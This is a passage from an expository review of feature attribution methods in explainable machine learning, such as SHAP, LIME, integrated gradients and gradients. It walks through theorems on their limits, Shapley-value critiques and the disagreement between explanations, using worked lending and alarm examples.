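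The theorem generalises this example. Each simple model in a class has a largest error, over all inputs, in approximating the complex model. Han and colleagues define the distance d between the complex model and the class as the smallest of these largest errors. In the example, d is 2. The theorem is that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood of a case, its largest error in some other neighbourhood of that case is at least d.

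The proof starts with any explanation and the input where its error is largest. That error must be at least d, because no simple model has a worst error below d. The points on the straight line from the case to that input form the new neighbourhood. For the tangent, the error is largest at 3 (and equally large at −1), and the new neighbourhood runs from 1 to 3.

The proof doesn't depend on how the explanation was produced, so it applies to any simple model offered as an imitation of f. It also puts no limit on how unrealistic the worst input can be. If a lender's model goes wrong only for applicants aged 200, that is still a failure under the theorem, even though it affects no real applicant. The size of d matters too, because one explanation might serve every range well enough if d is a hundredth of a point on a credit score.

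The theorem also concerns the largest error in a neighbourhood, whereas the methods minimise the average error. Between 1 and 3, the tangent's largest error is 4 but its average error is 4/3. An explanation can therefore have an acceptable average error over a neighbourhood and still be very inaccurate at some point in it.

Han and colleagues conclude that it is pointless to look for the best explanation until someone specifies a neighbourhood. This follows whenever d is too large to ignore, but the theorem doesn't show how to choose the neighbourhood, which depends on what the user wants to know. It also doesn't rule out a single procedure with an adjustable range. A program that fits the best line to whatever interval the user enters would produce all three lines in the table.

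When the model is as simple as the explanation, d is 0 and the theorem does not rule out an explanation that is accurate for every input. If f were 2x − 1 instead of x², the tangent would be exact everywhere. Allowing more complex explanations can also bring d to 0. For the lender's score J × D from the earlier example, the linear formula with the smallest worst error is −1/4 + J/2 + D/2, which is wrong by 1/4 for all four kinds of applicant. Adding a J × D term removes the error. *Can I trust you more?* (2018) proposed adding interaction terms like this to local explanations because they fit a curved region better than a linear formula does. These terms can make explanations long, since a model with 50 features has 1,225 pairs.

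### How much of the data an accurate explanation covers

Han and colleagues' theorem does not establish how large a range a simple explanation can cover before it becomes inaccurate. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) define a local explanation as a region around the case and a simple classifier for that region. They measure how often the classifier is wrong inside the region and what share of the population the region contains. If the region contains only the case itself, the classifier can be perfectly accurate, but the user learns nothing beyond the model's output.

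Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres that are close together. The model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the inner and outer spheres to the other. The explanation for a case on the outer sphere must be a linear classifier within a ball around that case. They prove that any such explanation either misclassifies at least a sixth of the data in its ball or covers at most 3^(1−n) of all the data, where n is the number of features. With 11 features, that limit is one case in 59,049.

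They built this example to be difficult, so it doesn't establish how small the regions are in ordinary applications. They expect similar results for images, but they base this on how published saliency maps look and didn't measure any regions. The example shows that high accuracy inside a region means little unless the explanation includes the region's size.

Small regions also make outside checks harder. An auditor who sees only a sample of cases, with the model's decisions and explanations, needs several cases from the same region to test one explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed can grow roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population the regions cover. They leave out Shapley values because it is unclear what region a Shapley value describes. Han and colleagues include Shapley values in their own analysis by treating a set of on/off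 switches as a neighbourhood, but this neighbourhood can contain combinations of features that no real person has.

### Model recovery as a test

Lundberg and Lee remarked that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Han and colleagues turn a similar idea into a criterion for choosing between methods, called model recovery. It requires that if the model being explained is itself one of the simple models used as explanations, some setting of the method's noise makes the method return that model exactly. Han and colleagues compare this to a sanity check, since a method that describes a straight line wrongly gives little reason to trust it on a curve.

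For the model 3a + b with a = 1 and b = 6, gradients and SmoothGrad return the coefficients, 3 and 1, so they meet the criterion. C-LIME can recover the coefficients too. If the baseline is zero, integrated gradients, gradient × input, LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value, which gives 3 and 6. These methods therefore fail the criterion for continuous features.

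A small change to the loss, in effect leaving out the multiplication by the input, would allow integrated gradients and gradient × input to pass. The same change helps methods that switch features on and off, but not always. Take the model sin(πx) at x = 1. The output is sin(π) = 0 with the feature on and sin(0) = 0 with it off. A method that tries only these two values cannot distinguish the model from a constant function, although the output reaches 1 at x = 0.5.

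For continuous features, Han and colleagues therefore recommend SmoothGrad, gradients, C-LIME or the modified versions of integrated gradients and gradient × input. For features that are either present or absent, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion. For other discrete features, such as a number of children, they find none of the eight methods suitable and suggest designing a new one. Choosing among the recommended methods still requires deciding which neighbourhood suits the purpose.

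The criterion is useful for catching methods that cannot describe even a simple model, but passing it is weak evidence that a method can describe a complex one. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a single-feature function that goes flat, integrated gradients credited the feature and gradients did not, even though only gradients pass the criterion.

There is also a good case that 3 and 6 are correct, because they are the amounts that a and b add to the output compared with zero. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes the slope of a function from its height and argues that testing SHAP against slopes is a mistake, because SHAP measures height. The criterion therefore favors methods that measure how fast the output changes with a feature over methods that measure how much the feature contributed.

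### Experiments on recovery

Han and colleagues tested the framework on two datasets. The first, from the World Health Organization, had 2,938 observations of countries, with 20 features for predicting life expectancy. The second, from the credit-scoring company FICO, had 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24 features for predicting whether the applicant would fall 90 days behind on payments. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, then explained the predictions for 100 randomly chosen test cases.

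The first experiment compared the standard software for seven of the methods with a version of each built from the formula. Each method most closely matched its own counterpart, which supports the mathematics. In the recovery test on life expectancy, SmoothGrad and gradients returned the linear regression's coefficients, while the other five returned the coefficients multiplied by the inputs. The same division appeared with logistic regression on the credit data.

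Han and colleagues designed their last experiment to illustrate the no-free-lunch theorem. They took the features that each method ranked lowest and either set them to zero or added random noise to them. A method did well if the output barely changed. Five methods did best when the features were set to zero, and SmoothGrad and gradients did best with noise.

This result is good evidence that a method's score depends on how the evaluator alters the inputs, but it doesn't show that the theorem is the cause. The pattern held across all the models, including linear regression, where d is 0 and the theorem imposes no limit. For example, in the model 3a + b with a = 1 and b = 6, setting b to zero lowers the output by 6 and setting a to zero lowers it by 3, so methods that rank b first score better on the zeroing test. Adding 0.1 to a changes the output by 0.3, while adding 0.1 to b changes it by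 0.1, so methods that rank a first score better when the test adds small noise. Each ranking is correct for its own test, and the two differ even though the model is linear. The networks were also a weak test of curvature, since all three had a test accuracy of 75% on the credit data, against 74% for logistic regression.

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) used models that add up separate terms, and tested whether explainers recover each term's contribution to the output rather than its coefficient. They argue that coefficients are the wrong standard for LIME and SHAP. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. On three datasets, covering house prices, criminal justice and FICO credit applications, SHAP's error was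 never above 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949.

SHAP thus did almost perfectly on the dataset where Han and colleagues found that KernelSHAP failed. The two papers differ more on what an attribution should equal than on what SHAP computes. Carmichael and Scheirer also adjusted for SHAP measuring contributions relative to an average, which makes their ground truth very close to SHAP's own definition when a model has no interactions. SHAP was also the best of the five methods they tried on 2,000 artificial models, but every method got worse as the number of features and interactions grew.

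LIME can have high errors without giving weight to the wrong features. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proved that, for a model that adds up one term per feature, LIME's coefficient for a feature depends only on that feature's own term, so a feature the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero.

Even when researchers agree on the correct explanation, which method comes closest to it can depend on how they measure similarity. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, compared LIME, SHAP and a local version of permutation importance on 20 datasets. They used logistic regression and naive Bayes models, whose log-odds split exactly into one contribution per feature. Permutation importance came closest to the true order of the features, while LIME came closest by cosine similarity and by ordinary distance. SHAP did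 not come closest on any of these measures, possibly because its values are relative to an average and the true contributions are not.

### Whether a common formula revives the hope of one method

If eight methods are versions of one formula, one program could compute all eight, so in a limited sense researchers have found a single method. But the user would still have to set the neighbourhood and the loss, and different settings suit different questions.

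*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to two other kinds of attribution. Data attribution scores each training example, and component attribution scores each internal part of a model. The paper shows that all three kinds rely on altering something and watching the output, on gradients, or on fitting a linear formula. Shapley values, for instance, can divide credit among features, training examples or neurons.

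These are similarities of technique. Removing a training example and retraining the model shows how that example affected the model, which changing an applicant's income cannot show. Zhang and colleagues say that feature, data and component attribution give complementary information. In one of their examples, feature attribution may give no sign that a model uses sensitive features, while component attribution finds neurons that encode a biased pattern. They only hypothesise that local function approximation covers data and component attribution as well. They expect unification to lead researchers to borrow ideas across fields, which does not require a single best method.

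*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) builds attributions from very simple functions and recovers several existing methods. It also shows how to tune an attribution to score well on a chosen evaluation metric, so the best attribution depends on the metric. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) drop the requirement that every method imitate the model, which lets them include methods that Han and colleagues had to exclude, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. They instead describe each method by the choices behind it, including its baseline and how it alters inputs. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. *GFGE* (2026) describes LIME, SHAP and other methods as arrangements of the same modules, and states that these descriptions do not validate the explanations'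 quality.

Some researchers still hope to settle the matter with a better definition. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, require an explanation to be supported by the probability distribution that the dataset represents. They argue that many existing methods fail this requirement, and report that their method, DFAX, is more effective and faster than leading alternatives. Their definition avoids judging a model on impossible applicants, which helps anyone asking about typical cases, but it chooses a range of inputs in advance. It may not suit a developer who wants to know what the lender's model does with a mistyped income, because the data may contain few such inputs.

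## What an importance score does not tell the reader

If a lender sends an applicant a list of feature attributions that is positive for income and zero for years at the current address, the applicant may conclude that earning more would raise the lender's score and that moving house would make no difference. Researchers draw similar conclusions. In 2021 Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the eligibility criteria of cancer trials, and wrote that values close to zero "correspond to eligibility criteria that had no effect" on their measure of survival.

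Neither inference is safe. The first can fail even when the model is linear. Suppose a lender subtracts 2 points for every thousand of debt, the average applicant owes 5,000, and this applicant owes 2,000. The Shapley value for debt is −2 × (2 − 5) = +6. It is positive because this applicant owes less than average, but borrowing more would still lower the score. A reader who knows both amounts and knows that the model is linear can recover the slope by dividing 6 by −3. For more flexible models, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no such calculation works in general.

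### One score, opposite behaviour

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the gap between the model's output for the case and its average output over the baseline:

φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline

Linearity concerns models that add up a separate function of each feature, f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). The functions themselves can be curved. A method is linear if, for any such model, feature j gets the score that the method would give it if fⱼ were the whole model. Completeness then fixes that score, because a single feature has to account for the entire gap:

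φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

When a model has no interactions, all complete and linear methods with the same baseline return the same scores. Each score compares the model's output at the case with its output at the baseline, so it doesn't show how the model behaves just beyond the case.

The table shows this for four models with one feature, where the baseline is 0 and the case to be explained is x = 1.

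| Model | Score for x | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x² − 1.5x | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5x | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5x − x² | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| x² − x | 0 | +1 |

The outputs of the first two models both go from 0 at the baseline to −0.5 at the case, so both get a score of −0.5. The first output reaches its lowest point at x = 0.75 and is rising at x = 1, while the second falls throughout. If x increases to 1.1, the first output rises by 0.06 and the second falls by 0.05. The third model has a positive score but a falling output, and the fourth has a score of zero although it responds to x more strongly than any of the others.

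### The general proof

A model can combine any local behaviour with any importance score. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and attributions are measured against a baseline applicant who earns 30,000. An applicant who earns 50,000 scores 60, and near that income the model adds one point for each extra thousand. The attribution for income is +20 if the model gives the baseline applicant 40 points, 0 if it gives 60, and −20 if it gives 80. In all three cases, earning another thousand would raise the score of the applicant on 50,000 by one point.

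Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this construction works for one feature of a model with any number of features. Someone can choose how the model responds to the feature near the case, and choose any number as the score. They can then change the model outside that neighbourhood until its average over the baseline produces that score. The resulting model behaves as chosen near the case, and every complete and linear method gives the feature the chosen score.

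The proof assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values around the case and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. When the baseline is the training data, one suitably placed training example is enough to meet the second assumption. Bilodeau and colleagues say the argument extends to discrete features with more than a few values. It therefore doesn't strictly cover a trial criterion that researchers either apply or drop, although zero scores can mislead there too, as later examples in this section show.

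The other assumption is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave as chosen near the case and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Large enough networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, can represent such functions. Linear regression can't, which is why the reader could recover the slope in the debt example.

Han and colleagues prove in their no-free-lunch theorem that a simple explanation must fail in some neighbourhood of the case. Here it can fail very close to the case, where people might expect a local explanation to be most reliable. The plain gradient does better on this narrow task. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, it always distinguishes models that respond to a feature from models that barely do, and that complete and linear methods cannot guarantee this.

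### What "no better than random guessing" means

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader as someone running a statistical test. The reader sees the scores and must choose between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with income near this applicant or that it falls. The reader may use any rule, including one that involves chance.

They measure the rule by its worst performance. Specificity is the lowest probability of answering "rising" over all the models that rise, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "falling" over all the models that fall. The theorem states that

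specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A reader who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and one who always answers "rising" gets 1 + 0 = 1. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a total above 1.

This is because the construction above gives a rising model and a falling model with identical scores. The reader has the same information about both, so they must answer "falling" with the same probability p for each. The specificity is then at most 1 − p and the sensitivity at most p.

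The theorem rules out a guarantee based on the scores alone. This is a much weaker claim than saying that readers of SHAP scores are right half the time. A rule could be correct for 95% of the models that lenders actually train and still fail the theorem's test, because a single pair of models can make it fail. A reader who wants a guarantee needs to know something more about the model, such as that it is linear.

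Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for models of the form axⁿ − x. When n = 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 1/2. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average just over 1/2, the attribution is about a/2 − 1, which is positive only when a is above 2. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign for the slope when a is between 1/2 and 2, which happens about 29% of the time.

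They put the error rate for this family of models between 25% and 50%, but they don't state the condition that the baseline averages about 0. If every baseline case is at 0.77, the squares still average more than 1/2, but the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time. How often a score misleads on average therefore depends heavily on the baseline, even for a model with one feature.

### Tests on eight datasets

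Training might not produce the awkward models in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five standard tabular datasets (the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein locations in bacteria and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 objects). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test examples. The networks for the seven classification tasks had average test accuracies between 80% and 100%.

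They found the right answers by running the model. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the example, changing only that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. The recourse task was to say whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. The other task was to detect whether the model was sensitive to the feature, meaning that the output varied more than it did for 80% of comparable feature changes. This second task stands in for looking for spurious features that the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

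SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, though not reliably. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for a slope to be a good guide.

The recourse result is partly due to the rule used to interpret the scores. Under that rule, raising a feature was expected to help whenever its score exceeded a threshold, regardless of whether the feature was above or below its baseline. In the debt example, a score of +6 would have been taken to mean that more debt would help. For a linear model with symmetrical data, the rule would be right about half the time, while a reader who divided each score by the feature's distance from its average would always be right. Ignoring the baseline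 may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. No feature can be below its minimum, so the sign of the score is less misleading.

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that published applications use scores this way, so the experiment is a fair test of the common inference. It is weaker evidence that the scores contain no usable information. The image tests also differ greatly from normal use, since each feature was a single pixel, whereas people usually look at regions of a heatmap.

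### Asking the model directly

The authors instead propose defining the task and then querying the model. If an applicant wants to know whether another 1,000 of income would raise the score, the lender can find out without an attribution method by running the model on the application with the higher income and comparing the output with the original score.

A question about a range of changes needs more queries. Suppose the lender wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 ever moves the output by 0.01 or more, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature does. If the output moves by 0.01, it must do so over a stretch of at least 0.01 in the feature, so it differs from the original over at least a fifth of the range. A random query in the range therefore detects the change with a probability of at least 1/5, and 11 queries detect it with a probability above 91%.

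The number of model runs needed grows exponentially when several features may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting a 1% change in output with over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs. SHAP also takes a lot of computation. Their SHAP estimates for the tabular datasets combined 100 background cases with 500 subsets of features, which is up to 50,000 altered inputs for one example. Finding the right answers by querying the model directly took 20 altered inputs per feature.

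Querying requires access to the model and knowledge of which change to test. The calculation also relied on a limit to how fast the output can change, which may be hard to establish for a large network. Bilodeau and colleagues present brute-force querying as a starting point because it comes with a guarantee that the more efficient methods they reviewed still lack.

### Relevant and irrelevant features

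The other argument against Shapley values comes from logic, and its examples need only a few on/off features. It uses the minimal sufficient sets described earlier, also called minimal sufficient reasons. The feature values in such a set guarantee the output, and removing any feature would lose that guarantee. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise.

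An irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the prediction, or to change it, because the features that appear in the minimal contrastive sets are exactly those that appear in the minimal sets that keep the prediction.

An alarm sounds if it detects smoke (A) or heat (B), so f = A or B. When there is smoke but no heat, A = 1, B = 0 and the output is 1. Smoke alone guarantees the alarm, and {A} is the only minimal sufficient reason. B is irrelevant, and changing it to 1 would not change the output. If all four combinations of A and B are equally common, the Shapley calculation starts from an average output of 3/4.

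| Order of revealing | Expected output at each step | Change credited to A | Change credited to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3/4 → 1 → 1 | +1/4 | 0 |
| B, then A | 3/4 → 1/2 → 1 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
| Average of the two | | 3/8 | −1/8 |

B gets −1/8 because someone who learns first that there is no heat has less reason to expect an alarm. The size of the score depends on the population. If only 4% of cases had heat, and half had smoke whether or not there was heat, B would get −0.01. B is irrelevant in both populations because relevance doesn't depend on how common each combination of heat and smoke is.

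### Relevant features that score zero

In a stronger example from Huang and Marques-Silva, a relevant feature gets a Shapley value of 0. The model's inputs are two checks and a switch. When the switch is 0, the output equals the first check, and when it is 1, the output equals the second. In the case being explained, all three inputs are 1. The switch is relevant because it and the second check together guarantee the output, and neither does so alone. The Shapley values are 1/8 for the first check, 3/8 for the second and 0 for the switch.

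The score is zero because the formula gives equal weight to two effects that cancel. If the reader knows only that the first check is 1, learning that the model uses the second check lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2. If the reader knows only that the second check is 1, learning that the model uses it raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that examples like this exist for every odd number of features from three upwards, so the problem also occurs in larger models.

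Changing the switch by itself would not alter the output here, since both checks are 1. A starker case appears in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023). It has two on/off features and these outputs:

| | Second feature = 0 | Second feature = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First feature = 0 | 0 | 4 |
| First feature = 1 | 3 | 3 |

When both features are 1, the output is 3. Switching off the first feature would change the output to 4, and switching off the second would leave it at 3. The Shapley values are 0 for the first feature and 1/2 for the second.

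If the outputs are amounts, such as prices, this is a clean counterexample to reading zero as "no effect". But Huang and Marques-Silva present them as class labels, and averaging labels makes little sense. Swapping the labels 3 and 4 gives the first feature a score of 7/8 and the second 3/8. Explaining whether the model predicts the present class, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, would instead give the first feature 1/2 and the second 0, in line with their relevance. The examples with yes-or-no outputs don't have this weakness.

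An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a decision tree equivalent to an alarm that sounds only if it is armed and exactly one of its three sensors is triggered. They consider the case where the alarm is armed, all three sensors are quiet, and the output is 0. The alarm would be silent whether or not it was armed, so being armed is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each sensor. Knowing that the alarm is armed doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, and knowing that the sensors are quiet then lowers it to 0.

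### How often the rankings conflict

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on/off features. In 99.67% of them, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero importance score for at least one input. An irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one for at least one input in 61.72% of the functions, and has the largest score for at least one input in 1.90%. In 11.90%, a relevant feature scores zero for at least one input.

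These percentages count a function as faulty if even one of its 16 inputs shows the problem. The problems are less common when counted by input. Irrelevant features outrank relevant ones about 105,000 times among roughly 1.05 million inputs, so this happens in at most 10% of them. The percentages also cover every possible function, most of which nobody would train.

Huang and Marques-Silva examined two published decision trees that are closer to practice. In the tree for medical diagnosis, an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs (19.7%). In the tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe, this happened for 82 of 486 inputs (about 17%). For models they built from five public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. The percentages for the two trees count every possible combination of features equally, including combinations of symptoms that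 few patients have.

The counts also do not distinguish tiny reversals from large ones. For one patient in the medical tree, place of residence is relevant but scores 0, while two irrelevant features score −0.0003 and 0.0004. Few people would decide differently because of such small differences. The gap is substantial for another patient, who the tree predicts has the disease. The absence of petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin) is irrelevant but scores −0.14, while the absence of vomiting is relevant but scores 0.04.

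### Whether the two measures compete

A defender of Shapley values could answer that the negative score in the petechiae case is correct, because the absence of spots made the diagnosis less likely and the tree reached it anyway based on other features. Relevance is a separate matter of whether the value is ever needed to guarantee the result.

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that, whatever the method, irrelevant features should count as unimportant and relevant ones should have some importance. This is their reply to an objection they anticipate, that the two measures can't be compared. They support their argument with adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change the model's prediction. They prove that an adversarial example that changes as few features as possible never changes an irrelevant one.

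That result adds less than it appears to, because a minimal set of features that changes the prediction when altered is almost by definition a minimal contrastive set, and relevance is already closely linked to those sets. The result confirms that relevance is the right notion for someone who wants to know the smallest change that would alter the prediction, but it does not show that everyone who asks what was important wants to know that.

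Their better argument concerns what proponents of Shapley values promised. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to predictions in 2010, wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. In the smoke alarm example, many readers would say that the absence of heat had no influence, yet its score is −1/8. The theorem guarantees a 0 only for a feature that never changes the expected output, whichever other features are known, and the heat sensor doesn't meet that condition. The theorem is correct, but describing it as a rule about "influence" can lead readers to expect a 0 here.

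Relevance also has a drawback because it is all or nothing. Twenty-four on/off features give about 16.8 million possible inputs, and a single exception among them can make a feature relevant. This strictness suits someone who needs a guarantee, perhaps for a safety system, but someone who wants to know what usually changes the output may find that nearly every feature is relevant.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, propose a score that is zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones. It is computed from a list of all the minimal sufficient reasons. A simple score of this kind would be the share of those reasons that contain the feature. In the smoke alarm, A would get 1 and B would get 0. In the model with the switch, the reasons are {first check, second check} and {second check, switch}, so the second check would get 1,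 and the first check and the switch would each get 1/2.

Such scores remove the conflict by addressing the logical question, but they omit some of the information in Shapley values. In the armed alarm example, being armed would score 0, so the reader would not learn that being armed had made the alarm more likely to sound. Huang and Marques-Silva also acknowledge that their measure will be hard to compute for complex models, because it requires a complete list of reasons.

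### Whether a method can be wrong

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that the whole concept of Shapley values for explanation is "fundamentally flawed". Freiesleben and König blame how people interpret the methods rather than the methods themselves. They are responding to papers showing that a developer can modify a model slightly so that SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals give almost any desired explanation. They think this proves that explanations are hard to interpret, and they recommend gathering more diverse evidence because no one can always fool every technique.

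The impossibility theorem largely supports them on the first point. The score of −0.5 for x² − 1.5x is correct as the difference it is defined to measure, and the mistake is to read it as a slope. But their remedy needs a qualification, because every complete and linear method with the same baseline gives the models in the proof the same score. An analyst who finds that SHAP and integrated gradients agree may therefore have learned nothing new about the local behaviour. The second piece of evidence has to come from outside that family, for instance from a gradient or a direct query.

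Readers are not always to blame for these errors. An applicant who takes a positive score as advice to earn more has misread it, but if the lender supplied the scores as advice, the lender made the error. Similarly, the promise about features without influence was an error by researchers proposing the method. Freiesleben and König's own demand for a stated purpose implies this, because a claim that a method serves a purpose can be false even when every number the method returns is correct.

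An importance score can also be numerically wrong. SHAP software usually estimates Shapley values instead of computing them exactly. Huang and Marques-Silva report that in their experiments its estimates essentially never matched the exact values, and even the order of the features almost never matched. They calculated the exact values assuming that all inputs are equally common, so the comparison is fair only if the software makes the same assumption. If it does, a wrong ranking is an error in the output, and the reader cannot correct it by interpreting the scores more carefully.

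## When explanations of the same prediction disagree

A lender that runs two explanation methods on one rejected application will often get two different lists of reasons, and this may be because the methods compute different quantities. The lists can also differ when the method stays the same, if someone changes a setting such as the baseline or retrains the model and gets an equally accurate one that works differently. Each cause requires a different response, and the lender can't tell from the lists alone which one applies.

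### Different methods on one model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) began *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by interviewing 25 data scientists about what they would count as a disagreement. All worked at US technology and finance companies and regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (the paper's headline 84%) had often seen the results conflict.

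The interviewees rarely compared the numbers, and 24 of them said values from different methods aren't comparable. Instead, they looked at which features ranked highest (21 people), whether the signs matched (19), the order of the top features (18), and the order of specific features they cared about, such as salary and credit score (16).

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method ranks an applicant's features as income (+), debt (−), age (+), and another ranks them as income (+), age (−), debt (−).

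| Measure | What it records | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
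| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order | 2/3 |

They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The tabular data covered 1,000 German loan applicants and 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, had labelled high or low risk. They also used news sentences and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks.

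On the COMPAS data, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs did not agree. On news sentences, rank agreement over the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

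Some of the higher scores mean little. Feature agreement on COMPAS compared each explanation's top five features, out of only seven. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the score cannot fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71.

The conflicts are unlikely to come from too little computation, because the researchers increased the sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing much. For COMPAS, they computed KernelSHAP from all 128 subsets of the features. They suggest that complex models are harder to describe, so different methods are wrong in different ways. This may contribute, but the gradient methods divided in the same way with logistic regression, a simple model. The same division, between slopes and contributions, appeared in Han and colleagues' recovery tests, so the conflicting results can both be correct.

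Two explanations can give the same feature opposite signs and both be correct. In the earlier debt example, the slope was −2 and the Shapley value was +6, and both were correct. Opposite signs alone therefore don't justify the conclusion of one interviewee, who had seen bankruptcy contribute positively to a loan denial in one explanation and negatively in another, and decided that the prediction could be trusted only with the first.

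To see how people resolve such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues ran an online study with 25 participants (24 according to the paper's introduction), about half of them from universities. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When a pair disagreed, participants picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. The most common reasons were that a method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing explanations by intuition is especially risky when looking for faults in a model, because an explanation that reveals a fault is likely to look odd.

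Fourteen participants said they had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, five described no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity to the model. The paper's claim that 86% used arbitrary rules or had no solution is therefore based on 12 people.

### One method with different settings

Two analysts can use the same method on the same model and still disagree because they chose different points of comparison. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two features, as the lender's score J × D does. When a successful applicant with a steady job and no debt is compared with an applicant who has no job and is in debt, integrated gradients assign 1/2 to each feature. When the same applicant is compared with one who has a job but is in debt, they assign 1 to D and 0 to J, because only D differs.

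How a Shapley calculation handles correlated features is a less visible setting. Suppose the lender's form also records Z, which is 1 if the applicant has a phone contract. Everyone with a steady job has one and nobody else does, so Z always equals J. The model doesn't use Z. The applicant whose score we want to explain has J = 0, D = 0 and Z = 0, and so scores 0, compared with an average of 1/4.

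Correlation-breaking Shapley values, usually called interventional, keep the known features and copy the unknown ones from a randomly chosen applicant. The model ignores Z, so learning that Z = 0 changes nothing. The phone contract therefore gets 0, and J and D get −1/8 each, as they did without Z.

Conditional Shapley values account for correlations between features by averaging only over applicants who share the known features. Someone who learns that Z = 0 can now infer that the applicant has no job, so the expected score falls from 1/4 to 0. Learning J or D first has the same effect, and the features learned later don't change the score. Each feature comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3 × (−1/4) = −1/12.

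Both sets of values add up to −1/4, and people call both SHAP values. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models built from decision trees, can produce either version. Sarpong and Commey point out that a Shapley value is a definite quantity only once the analyst says which version it is.

Researchers describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. One argument for being true to the model is that an applicant who read −1/12 for the phone contract might sign up for one, but the score would not change. Another is that recording Z changed D's value from −1/8 to −1/12, although the model and the applicant stayed the same.

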